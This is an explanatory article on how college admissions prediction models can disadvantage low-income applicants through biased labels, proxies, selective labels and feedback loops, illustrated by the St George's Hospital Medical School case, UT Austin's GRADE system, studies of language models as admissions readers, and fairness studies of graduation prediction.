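# Admissions Prediction Models, Low-Income Applicants and Feedback Loops in Training Data

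## How an admissions model learns, and whose results it never sees

An admissions prediction model is a computer program that uses a college application to estimate how likely the applicant is to be admitted, enrol or graduate. Colleges use the estimates to decide which files their staff read first, whom to admit and how much financial aid to offer. The program bases each estimate on earlier applicants whose results the college already has, and those results depended partly on money and schooling. The model may therefore reject applicants from low-income families at a higher rate than others. If it rejects one of them by mistake, the college usually does not find out, because the applicant never attends, and the mistake can carry over into the next version of the model.

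### From application to decision

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, follow an imagined college through the whole process. The college starts with past students and records inputs for each: high school grades, standardized test scores, the number of activities and leadership posts, and measures of the language in the essay. It also records an outcome label, the result it wants to predict, such as whether the student completed a degree. Real applications can contain many more inputs. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2025), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used applications to the computer science department of the University of California, Irvine, which had about 140 inputs each, including a flag for low income.

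Training is the search for a rule that links the inputs to the label. In the simplest case, the software tries different weights for inputs such as grades and test scores, and keeps the weights whose predictions come closest to the recorded labels. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people often confuse. A "trainer" searches the old records to produce a "screener", which then scores new applicants. The distinction is useful when something goes wrong, because people chose the outcome, the candidate inputs and the sample of past students that the trainer used.

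The screener gives each new application a score between 0 and 1. If the label is graduation and the model is good, about 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 would graduate. The college then chooses a threshold t, admits an applicant with inputs x if their score s(x) ≥ t, and rejects them otherwise.

Textbook models often fix the threshold t at 0.5. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) explain in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that a college with a limited number of places cannot do this. With q places, it can rank everyone and take the top q, so the threshold is the score of the applicant in position q. Someone who scores 0.62 may get in one autumn but not the next, with an identical file, because more strong applications arrived. This affects marginal applicants, whose scores are just above or below the threshold.

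Colleges that use these models generally leave part of the decision to people. An admissions officer may read every file and treat the score as one more piece of information. Or the office may read only the files that score above a threshold, so that a score below it is almost the same as rejection by the model.

### Three different labels

The choice of label is important because the label alone determines what counts as a good prediction during training. Colleges use three labels, and prior advantage (the money, schooling and family support an applicant had before applying) affects each in a different way.

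An admissions model can be trained to predict past admission decisions. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained a model on past admission data from a selective American college and evaluated it on 13,248 applications, aiming to sort files into manageable groups for human readers. Such a model imitates the admissions office, so it favors applicants whose earlier advantages helped them gain whatever past readers rewarded. If those readers liked Advanced Placement courses, the college-level classes that some American high schools offer, the model will favor them too, and students in low-income school districts are less likely to have had the chance to take any. Because places were limited, each past decision also depended on who else applied that year, which a model that scores applicants one at a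 time cannot represent.

In a model that predicts enrolment, the label is whether an admitted applicant took up the place. Colleges want to predict this because they have to fill a class without overfilling it. Family money affects the label directly, since parents who can pay the full price can accept an offer that a low-income family has to turn down.

A model can also be trained to predict success in college, such as grades, passing a course or completing a degree on time. This is probably what most people imagine an admissions model predicts, and it is the label in which prior advantage is hardest to separate from ability. A student who went to a well-funded school and does not need a job during term has better odds of finishing, but the degree record shows only that the student finished. Kizilcec and Lee add that poor access to learning resources, bias among graders and stereotype threat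 (the strain of fearing to confirm a stereotype about one's group) can all lower the grades of historically disadvantaged students. A model trained on those grades will learn the correlation between disadvantage and lower grades, whatever its cause.

Gaps in predictions are not always errors. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that if some groups had worse schools, their applications may be weaker on average, and a screener that scores them lower may be forecasting accurately. Better data will not settle whether a college should act on an accurate forecast that reflects disadvantage.

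The three labels also cover different groups of applicants. Every past applicant has an admission decision, but only admitted applicants have an enrolment result, and only those who enrolled have grades or a degree from that college. A model of past decisions therefore does not have the missing-label problem that a model of graduation has. Its problem comes at the next update, when it is trained partly on decisions that an earlier version influenced.

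### Unequal rates and unequal errors

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means applying a rule that openly considers a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but rejects one group at a markedly higher rate, regardless of intent. Most problems with admissions models would fall under disparate impact, since hardly anyone sets out to build a model that rejects low-income applicants.

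One way to measure a gap in admissions is to divide the lower admission rate by the higher one. Suppose a college admits 400 of 1,000 higher-income applicants and 100 of 500 low-income applicants. The rates are 40% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The college's ratio is well below 0.8, and to reach it the college would have to admit 160 low-income applicants instead of 100, a rate of 32%.

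The rule concerns jobs, not college admissions, and does not cover income. It also doesn't settle what a court would require of a college. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, the National Law Review reported. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the ratio is simple to calculate, and computer scientists use it for many kinds of groups under the name "p%-rule". Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague apply it to low-income applicants.

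Deleting the income field tends to be a disappointing remedy, because other inputs act as proxies for income. Postcodes are a good guide to family income, and SAT scores correlate strongly with socioeconomic status. Even inputs that each correlate only slightly with income can together let a model behave as though it had the field. Deleting the field can also do harm. Writing about race, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of a particular race, only a model with access to race can detect that those students earn better college grades than their letters would suggest, and adjust. The same reasoning seems to apply to income, provided the college has grades for enough low-income students to reveal the pattern.

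The ratio doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants would have done well. Assessing that requires two more concepts, false negatives and calibration. A false negative is an applicant predicted to fail who would have succeeded, such as a student the college rejects for a low score who would have earned the degree. Calibration means that predicted success rates match actual rates within each group. If the model gives a set of low-income applicants a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should graduate, and the same should hold for higher-income applicants with that score.

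A model can pass the calibration test and still make many more false negatives in one group than in another. Suppose the model at the same invented college gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3, with the threshold at 0.5.

| | Higher-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Admitted, with a score of 0.8 | 400 | 100 |
| Admitted applicants who graduate | 320 | 80 |
| Rejected, with a score of 0.3 | 600 | 400 |
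| Rejected applicants who would have graduated | 180 | 120 |
| Share of all potential graduates whom the college rejects | 36% | 60% |

Both scores are exactly right in both groups. Yet the college turns away 60% of the low-income applicants who would have graduated, against 36% of the others, because a larger share of low-income applicants are in the lower band. Kizilcec and Lee warn that sufficiency, a condition closely related to calibration, may offer only a weak guarantee of fairness. Equal error rates usually require a different threshold for each group, which conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a college should treat similar applicants alike.

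### Outcomes that never reach the records

A real college could not fill in the bottom two rows of that table, because it has degree records for the 500 students it admitted and none for the 1,000 applicants it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, in which only the patients whom doctors choose to test get a confirmed diagnosis. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court, which is the outcome a bail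 model is meant to predict.

If half of the rejected low-income applicants in the table would have graduated, instead of 30%, the model's score of 0.3 would be much too low for them, and the false negatives in that group would rise from 120 to 200. The college's records would not change. They would still show 80 graduates among 100 low-income students, as the model predicted, and a calibration check on those students would find no error.

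*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem in a footnote. In one, the label exists for everyone but is hidden from the decision-maker. In the other, the label exists only if the person is accepted. Admissions has both. A rejected applicant may well graduate from another college, and a researcher with wide enough records could find that out. But the grades that applicant would have earned at the college that rejected them do not exist.

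### The loop

Together, these pieces form a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions change the data used to train its successor. A college trains a model on a label, such as graduation, that prior advantage helped to produce. The model gives low-income applicants lower scores on average, and some who would have graduated fall below the threshold. The college rejects them, so its records never show that they would have succeeded. When the college retrains the model on newer data, it has records only for the students the earlier model let through. Nothing in those records contradicts the low scores, so the college scores the next applicants with a model that has the same fault or a worse one.

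Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe the same cycle in general form and give school admissions as one example, though their experiments concern lending. The decision-maker publishes a model, people respond to it, the model scores them, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those who score at or above the threshold. They also show that retraining only on accepted people can, in the worst case, produce a model very far from the one that complete data would give.

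Missing outcomes do not by themselves lower a model's later predictions for low-income applicants. The low-income students who are admitted have passed a demanding selection process, and if they graduate at high rates, a retrained model might score later low-income applicants higher. A college might also practice exploration, admitting some applicants its model would reject in order to see how they do. However, a model fitted to very few low-income students may predict badly for them, and good overall accuracy can hide this. The overall effect depends on the label, the threshold, the form of the model and the number of students involved.

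A model can affect its own future data through financial aid as well as through rejections. A college that predicts enrolment may use the prediction to decide how much aid to offer. Whether a low-income applicant enrols depends heavily on that offer, so a small one can lead the applicant to decline, and the refusal is then recorded as a fact about how applicants of that kind behave. The applicant was admitted and the outcome is on file, but the college's own price helped to create that outcome.

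The other feedback loop runs through the applicants, who adjust to whatever they believe a college rewards. This is the central concern of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the population they predict. Some adjustments are real improvements, such as better preparation that also leads to better college work, while others raise the score without changing the outcome. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a test preparation course: SAT scores predict college grades, but paying for a course that raises a student's score doesn't by itself raise their grades. Families with more money can buy more of this coaching.

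Predictions can also change who applies. In the 2024–25 application year, New York City's education department began showing students a low, medium or high estimate of their chances at each of its high schools, as Dong and colleagues describe. A student who sees "low" may not apply. The system simulates the schools' known admission rules instead of learning from past results, but a college applicant could respond to a learned estimate in the same way. The next model's data would then lack both the application and its outcome.

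## St George's Hospital Medical School and later programs that imitate or replace admissions readers

By 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London was using a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. The program predicted how the school's own selection panel would grade an application form, not the applicant's later grades or chance of graduating. It matched the panel closely enough to reproduce its discrimination against women and ethnic minorities. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* traces the beginnings of algorithmic bias to this case. The case concerned race and sex, not income, but the same process would reproduce bias against low-income applicants, or any other group, if past readers had marked them down.

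### The program and its discovery

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between readers. According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen studied how staff made their choices, wrote a program to match, and kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. Franglen adjusted the rules by hand, unlike in modern machine learning, but his program was meant to reproduce people's decisions, as are current models that learn from past admissions.

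The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program included the inferred race and the applicant's sex in the score that decided who got an interview. Surname and birthplace were more deliberate proxies than a postcode in a modern model, because someone had to classify each applicant and enter the answer.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a screen in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing forms. At Collier's request, Evans entered an applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, and only the first version would have got an interview. Evans added that the program penalized ethnicity much more heavily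 than sex. Collier's account covers one applicant and was written more than thirty years later, but the test was about as clean as an outsider could run, since nothing else in the application changed.

St George's may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year (3%) purely because of their sex or origin, according to *A Blot on the Profession*. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, some 500 people, and offered places to roughly 70% of those. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 of them would have received an offer each year.

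People inside the school had several chances to stop this. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. Collier had written to the dean four times to ask about a handwritten number on the forms and got one reply, which did not address his concerns. The day after he saw the screen, he and Aggrey Burke, a colleague who worked on racism in medicine, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act.

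The commission's 1988 report found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. This was disparate treatment, not only disparate impact, because race was an input to the score. The commission decided not to issue a formal non-discrimination notice. The school cooperated, tried to trace people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. That is very few compared with up to 60 lost interviews a year, but it is hard to see how the school could have made amends to the others, who had presumably gone elsewhere years earlier.

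Most of the commission's recommendations were about staff. It said that everyone who takes part in selection should find out what a program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about racial origin, because nobody could measure racial discrimination without that information. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most of its neighbors. But the share of students is little evidence of fair selection unless the share of applicants is also known. Similarly, a college today that doesn't record which applicants are poor cannot calculate their admission rate.

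### When accuracy means copying

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. That seems right, and it is the trouble with using past decisions as the label. Write the panel's grade for an applicant as

y = m − b·g

where m is the grade the record deserves, g is 1 for applicants from a group the panel marks down and 0 for everyone else, and b is the size of the penalty. A program that predicted m would be wrong by b for every applicant in the group. A program that predicted m − b·g would be right every time. Any search for the closest match to the panel, by hand or by software, therefore moves toward the biased version, and the measured accuracy goes up as it does. If the program has no field for g, proxies will do nearly as well.

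A model that imitates admissions readers can also be more biased than they are, because a threshold can turn a small difference in probability into opposite decisions. Suppose readers interview 55% of higher-income applicants with a certain academic record and 45% of low-income applicants with the same record. A model that predicts both rates perfectly and uses a threshold of 0.5 will select all of the higher-income applicants for interview and none of the low-income ones. If the college then retrains on those decisions, the rates in the new data are 100% and 0%, and the next model learns a far stronger preference for higher-income applicants than the readers had.

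There is no sign that St George's went through this second step. Franglen told Collier that the program "used to be worse", which suggests that someone had adjusted it the other way. But once the computer did all the initial selection, the school had no fresh panel gradings of the whole pool to check it against. Those gradings would only have shown whether the program still agreed with the panel. A model trained to predict graduation can at least be checked against something other than the readers' opinion.

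### GRADE at the University of Texas

About thirty years after Franglen finished tuning his program, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built one with much the same aim. Applications to its PhD program had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and reading each file at least twice would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe the model, which predicted whether the admissions committee would admit each applicant. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and used it on 588 new ones in 2013.

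GRADE is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and left only 58 of the 427 inputs with nonzero weights.

One of the heaviest weights went to the college an applicant had last attended. Faculty sorted colleges into "elite", "good" and "other", and GRADE also calculated how often the department had admitted people from each one. The calculation starts from a general guess and shifts it as cases accumulate:

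estimated admission rate = (α + admitted) / (α + admitted + β + rejected)

α and β set the starting estimate. If α is 1 and β is 9 (invented values), that estimate is 10%. After ten applicants from a college are rejected and none admitted, it falls to 1/20, or 5%. GRADE used the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, but the two rise and fall together. This single input contains a small feedback loop, because each time the system updates its records, past rejections make the next applicant from that college look weaker, however different that applicant may be.

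The college an applicant attended is a plausible proxy for family money. Manish Raghavan, then a PhD candidate at Cornell studying bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed that such a system would probably make mistakes about underrepresented groups and "people who don't have the resources to be attending elite institutions". He was also surprised that nobody seemed to have audited the scores across demographic groups. Without an audit, it is reasonable to suspect harm to low-income applicants, but that harm has not been measured.

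In 2013 GRADE sorted the files into 27 likely admits, 148 possible admits and 413 likely rejects, but it did not make the final decisions. The committee had to read in full only the possible admits. For the others, a reviewer checked the score, which took about four minutes instead of twenty. The number of full reviews fell from 1,125 in 2011 to 362 in 2013. The designers estimated that reviewing took 145 hours in total, compared with 549 under the traditional process.

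The four-minute check probably gave some protection. Waters and Miikkulainen found that the largest disagreements involved files that GRADE scored very low and readers rated as middling, so readers did sometimes overrule it. But Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a reader who knows the algorithm has rejected someone will inevitably look at the file differently.

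If Rolston is right, the published accuracy is hard to interpret. GRADE matched the committee's 2013 decision for 87.1% of applicants, when rejecting everyone would have matched 84.4%. But the committee had seen GRADE's scores before it decided, so some of the agreement may be due to the model's influence. The designers also report that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections. They counted a rejection as false only if the committee had admitted the applicant, so rejecting someone who would have earned a PhD counted as correct if the committee had rejected them too.

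Waters and Miikkulainen expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions were added to its training data. Most of those new labels would come from files that had received only a check. As the labels accumulated, GRADE would get better at predicting the committee's decisions, but those decisions would increasingly reflect GRADE's own earlier scores. It is unclear how often the department retrained the system. Rolston complained that the department had captured the committee's biases as of 2013 and used them ever since, which would mean that the bias stayed fixed rather than grew.

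The designers defended GRADE by pointing out that the model gave zero weight to gender, ethnicity and national origin when they offered these as inputs. They concluded that the department admitted students on academic merit. That conclusion is too strong, because this kind of training drops any input that adds little to the others. A zero weight for gender shows only that gender added little to the prediction beyond the applicant's college, grades and letters. Critics argued that those inputs already carried the bias. For example, recommendation letters tend to describe women and men in different words, and GRADE turned letters into word counts.

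The university and the department gave different reasons for ending GRADE. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in data and software had made it too difficult to maintain. In a tweet on December 1, 2020, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the department said it had phased GRADE out because it knew that such systems could encode bias. Online criticism had spread the day before, but the department had stopped using the program in "early 2020", according to Texas Standard, so the criticism is more likely to have prompted the announcement than the decision.

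### Replacing the SAT as a sorting rule

Whether copying past readers harms disadvantaged applicants depends on what the readers valued and what the copy replaces. The college that Lee and colleagues studied in 2023 had long sorted its applications into top, middle and bottom pools by SAT or ACT score, and its staff began with the top pool. When the pandemic made tests optional, the college needed another way to sort. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the applications from 2019–20, leaving out the SAT and ACT scores, and tested it on the other 2,650. They then compared the college's top pool of 1,509 applicants with a pool of the same size chosen by the model.

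| | SAT top pool | Model's top pool | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all admitted applicants it contains | 82.5% | 91.9% | |
| Underrepresented minorities | 8.7% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| Women | 28.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Children of alumni and other "legacy" applicants | 3.6% | 5.0% | 9.1% |

In every row, the model's pool is closer to the admitted class than the SAT rule's pool is. This is a large improvement for women and minorities, but the model's pool also comes closer to reflecting the college's preference for legacy applicants. The comparison does not cover low-income or first-generation applicants (those whose parents did not complete college), which the researchers list as a limitation.

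Excluding test scores from a model's inputs does not remove their influence on the admissions decisions it learns from. Staff had read the applicants with top SAT scores first while filling a fixed number of places, so a strong applicant with a low score may have missed a place partly because their application was read late. A model trained on those decisions could learn to rank such applicants low.

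Lee and colleagues suggest using the low pools in nearly the opposite way to GRADE. A college could aim to double the acceptance rate in those pools and ask staff to look for qualified people who don't fit the usual profile, which would be a mild form of exploration.

### Removing race and family background

The inputs to the model in that study included race, sex and family background. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, so American colleges had to take race out of such models. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, estimated the effect of doing so at a selective, engineering-focused university. (Jinsook Lee led this study, and Hansol Lee led the one on SAT scores.) Using 59,833 applications from four years, they trained a model on the first three years to predict admission, ranked the 15,540 applicants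 of the fourth, and looked at the top fifth, which staff would read first.

This study does measure income, counting applicants as low-income if they had an application fee waiver. They made up 32.3% of the pool. The last column of the table is the admission ratio from the previous section, calculated from the published shares for places in the top fifth.

| Inputs the model could use | Low-income share of the top fifth | Ratio of rates |
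|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 0.94 |
| Everything except race | 26% | 0.74 |
| Nothing on race, sex, income, citizenship, family education or type of school | 16% | 0.40 |

With all inputs, low-income applicants did almost as well as others. The ratio of their results to others' fell below 0.8 without race, and to half of that without any background information. First-generation applicants made up 27% of the top fifth with all inputs, 26% without race, and 11% without any background information. The researchers removed all 29 background inputs at once, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the income information.

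The models given less information were no better at identifying the applicants the college wanted. Whichever model did the ranking, between 46% and 49% of the top fifth had been admitted or waitlisted. Average test scores rose by about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. A likely explanation is that past readers had judged grades and activities in light of an applicant's circumstances. Without data on those circumstances, a model can't reproduce such judgments and compares raw records, with no adjustment for prior advantage.

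Information about the group made the harm at St George's possible, but here it protected the group because the readers had used it in the applicants' favor. Readers elsewhere may not use it that way. Jinsook Lee and colleagues cite 2023 research by Chetty and others on the most selective private colleges, which admitted children from the richest 1% of families at higher rates, mostly because of athletic recruitment, legacy status and high ratings for activities outside class. A model trained on those colleges' decisions would presumably learn to favor the rich, and an income field could make that easier.

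The study's other finding is about luck. The researchers trained the same model 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of the same past applications, and recorded how often each applicant landed in the top fifth. Their measure of consistency is the chance that two of the models agree about an applicant:

consistency = 1 − 2·M₀·M₁ / (M(M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top fifth and M₀ the number that did not. An applicant put in the top fifth by half of the models scores about 0.5, and one put there by all or none of them scores 1. With a cutoff of 0.95, 60% of applicants were reliably outside the top fifth and 9% were reliably in it, while the result for the other 31% depended on the sample. So more than half of the places in any one top pool went to people whom an equally good model might have left out. Without race, the share reliably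 in the top fifth fell to 5%.

A marginal applicant's low rank may reflect nothing about the applicant. If staff fill the class before they reach the applicant's file, the rejection goes into the next model's training data, where the error can affect later admissions seasons.

### Language models as readers

GRADE and the two ranking models learned from one institution's decisions. A college can give an application to a general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, and ask for a decision without supplying any past ones. Any bias will then come from the text the model was trained on and the way its developers tuned it.

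Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, tested the direction of that bias in four small open models, Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They invented 30,000 applicants, drawing a family income for each and then generating a record based on it. Income correlated at about 0.4 with SAT scores and about 0.15 with school grades, and richer applicants were more likely to have attended private school and held leadership posts. Each file gave a postcode and stated whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver and whether they would be the first in the family to attend college, but it included no essays or letters. The researchers told the model to act as a committee member at one of 60 real American colleges and answer with one word, "admit" or "reject". They made 4.8 million such requests.

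The models favored low-income applicants. When the instructions gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model, among applicants with similar academic records. When the instructions gave the exact rate, a waiver multiplied the odds by 4.15 for Gemma, which would raise a 10% chance of admission to about 32%. At the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of the most disadvantaged fifth of applicants with top academic records, more than four times its rate for the most advantaged fifth with equally good records.

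The models favored applicants whose files explicitly marked them as disadvantaged, but where the only clue to income was an address or type of school, they slightly favored applicants from richer postcodes and private schools. If a college removed the fee-waiver and first-generation fields to be neutral, the overall tilt toward disadvantaged applicants might shrink or even reverse, though the experiment did not test this.

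The researchers also repeated about 240,000 requests, this time asking the models to justify each decision in up to five sentences. In the paper's regression, the advantage from a fee waiver or first-generation status generally shrank but did not reverse. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as a stronger tilt toward low-income applicants, and the models did often cite hardship when they reversed a rejection. Admission rates were also erratic. Without explanations, Llama rejected nearly everyone, while Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants to colleges that accept fewer than 15%. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would treat the same applications.

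Real applications contain essays, which reveal information about income. Alvero and colleagues found in 2020 that even simple text-analysis programs could distinguish essays by students of different income levels, as Jinsook Lee and colleagues recount. A later paper by Alvero's group, which Hansol Lee and colleagues cite, used 60,000 applications and found that essay content and style were both strongly related to household income. A language model that reads essays therefore has a proxy for income in every application, whatever fields the college deletes. It is unclear whether the model would use that proxy for or against poorer applicants, but the postcode result is a reason not to assume it would help them.

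### Use in 2026

The number of colleges using any of these tools is uncertain. On September 7, 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to examine how colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships, and how widespread the practice is. The committee also asked how colleges check that the results are accurate and impartial toward applicants.

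Growing application numbers put pressure on colleges to automate. Students submitted 9.4 million first-year applications through the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share, in the 2025–26 season, 5% more than the year before. The committee's letter cites media reports of colleges using AI to review essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. Later that month, the group Student Defense warned that AI in admissions, recruitment and financial aid could lead to discriminatory targeting of students (Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*).

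Some colleges have stated publicly that AI only supplements human readers and makes no decisions. According to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, other reports suggest that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it. There can be little difference between the two in practice. The University of Texas also maintained that GRADE never admitted or rejected anyone, but in 2013 reviewers did no more than check its score for most files.

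## Predicting graduation from United States national data

A model that predicts graduation can make more mistakes about some groups than others, even though it does not learn from admissions readers' opinions. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) measured such mistakes using a federal survey that followed a national sample of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They reported results by race and ethnicity but gave no separate error rate for low-income students, although family background was among the inputs. The same method could be used to compare error rates by income, but the published figures do not provide that comparison.

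### Errors by race

From a dataset of 15,244 students, the researchers used those who had attended a four-year college, and for the main results they dropped anyone with missing data. The models predicted whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school. The 27 inputs included grades, family background and the share of pupils at the student's high school who received free or reduced-price lunches. They also included grades and credits from the first year of college, according to Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*. Those college grades and credits don't exist yet when an admissions office makes its decisions, so a real admissions model would probably be less accurate.

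The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of the students, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 30 such splits. They tried logistic regression and three other common methods: a decision tree, which sorts students through a series of questions; a random forest, which combines many trees; and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates graduates from everyone else. The four were about equally accurate, at 77% on average. This is a modest improvement over predicting that every student would graduate, which would have been right roughly 70% of the time.

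The table gives the random forest's results.

| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who graduated | 73% | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| Students the model expected to graduate | 89% | 84% | 61% | 60% |
| False negatives, as a share of graduates | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| False positives, as a share of non-graduates | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |

If a college had used this model to choose its students, it would have turned away about one in five of the Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, compared with one in eight of the white students who did. The model also exaggerated the differences between groups. The actual graduation rates of white and Black students differed by 16 percentage points, while the predicted rates differed by 24.

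The model's predictions of failure were wrong most often for white students, even though these figures seem to show that it underestimates Black and Hispanic students. About 72 of every 100 white students graduated, and the model wrongly predicted failure for 12% of them, or 8.6 students. It correctly predicted failure for 35% of the other 28, or 9.9 students. So among students predicted to fail, 47% of white students graduated anyway, compared with 34% of Hispanic students and 26% of Black students.

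### Four attempts at correction

Gándara and colleagues then tried four standard methods for reducing the disparities. The methods could handle only two groups, so the researchers put white and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other. The results below are for the random forest.

Reweighting, which here made successful students from the disadvantaged group count for more during training, barely helped. Gándara and colleagues concluded that the shortage of such students in the data was not a key source of the bias. That is evidence against a common explanation, but reweighting can only give more influence to students already in the data and cannot add people who never went to college.

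A second method, the disparate impact remover, alters the input data. If values such as native language or family structure indicate a student's ethnicity, the method shifts them until the groups' distributions overlap and the values no longer indicate ethnicity. This reduced the gaps, most clearly for Black students, but the groups' predicted graduation rates still differed.

Exponentiated gradient reduction makes fairness part of training by fitting the model repeatedly, changing the weight on each student until the predictions come close to meeting a chosen fairness condition. It was the most effective method overall, narrowing the gaps in both predicted graduation and errors, but it did not remove them. It reduced false negatives more for Hispanic students than for Black students.

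The last method, a meta fair classifier, trains a second model to adjust the first one's predictions. It reduced the differences in error rates but not the difference in predicted graduation, and its results varied more from one split to the next. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. That is odd, because a fairness condition normally reduces accuracy somewhat, and the other methods lowered it by one or two points. Such a large gain suggests that the original models failed to use a lot of useful information, and the result would be worth reproducing.

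According to Gándara and Anahideh, methods of the last two kinds cut the false-negative rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. This drop is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, because a model that predicted success for everyone would have no false negatives.

### Virginia's community colleges

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) examined the same conflict between measures in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*. They used records from Virginia's community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and admit almost anyone. This study also concerns race. Its models were meant to find students who needed tutoring or advice. One model, built from about 5 million course enrolments, predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a course. The other predicted whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. Each had nearly 300 inputs.

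When the researchers compared Black and white students with similar scores, the Black students did somewhat worse. Among students in the lowest 30% of scores for course completion, 53.8% of white students passed with a C or better, compared with 47.2% of Black students. In the degree model, the figures were 4.1% for white students and 3.4% for Black students.

To measure the effect, Bird and colleagues started with the students a college would flag for help. They added the Black student with the next-lowest score, removed the white student with the highest score, and repeated the exchange until the two flagged groups succeeded at equal rates. For the lowest tenth of scores in the course model, the corrected list had 23.3% more Black students and 14% fewer white students. Under the original model, Black students would have received too little help because it overestimated their chances of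 success. The researchers note that the error rates used in earlier studies would have led them to conclude that the model underestimated those chances.

The model's error has the opposite effect when a high score brings a reward. Black students with high scores in the degree model also did worse than white students with similar scores, so the error would have favored Black students if a college had used the model to fill an honors program. Admission to a selective college is more like admission to an honors program than like tutoring.

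An invented example shows how a model can overrate a group and still reject more of its future graduates. Each income group has 1,000 applicants, and the college admits everyone who scores above 0.5. The scores are accurate in the middle column, while every low-income score is 10 percentage points too high in the last column.

| | Higher-income | Low-income, accurate scores | Low-income, inflated scores |
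|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100, 200, 300, 400 |
| Share at each score who would graduate | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% |
| Future graduates admitted | 500 | 200 | 170 |
| Future graduates rejected | 100 | 200 | 130 |
| False negatives, as a share of future graduates | 17% | 50% | 43% |
| False positives, as a share of non-graduates | 50% | 17% | 19% |

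When the scores are accurate, the gap in false negatives exists because a larger share of low-income applicants score below the threshold, as in the first section's example. Inflating their scores closes only a small part of the gap.

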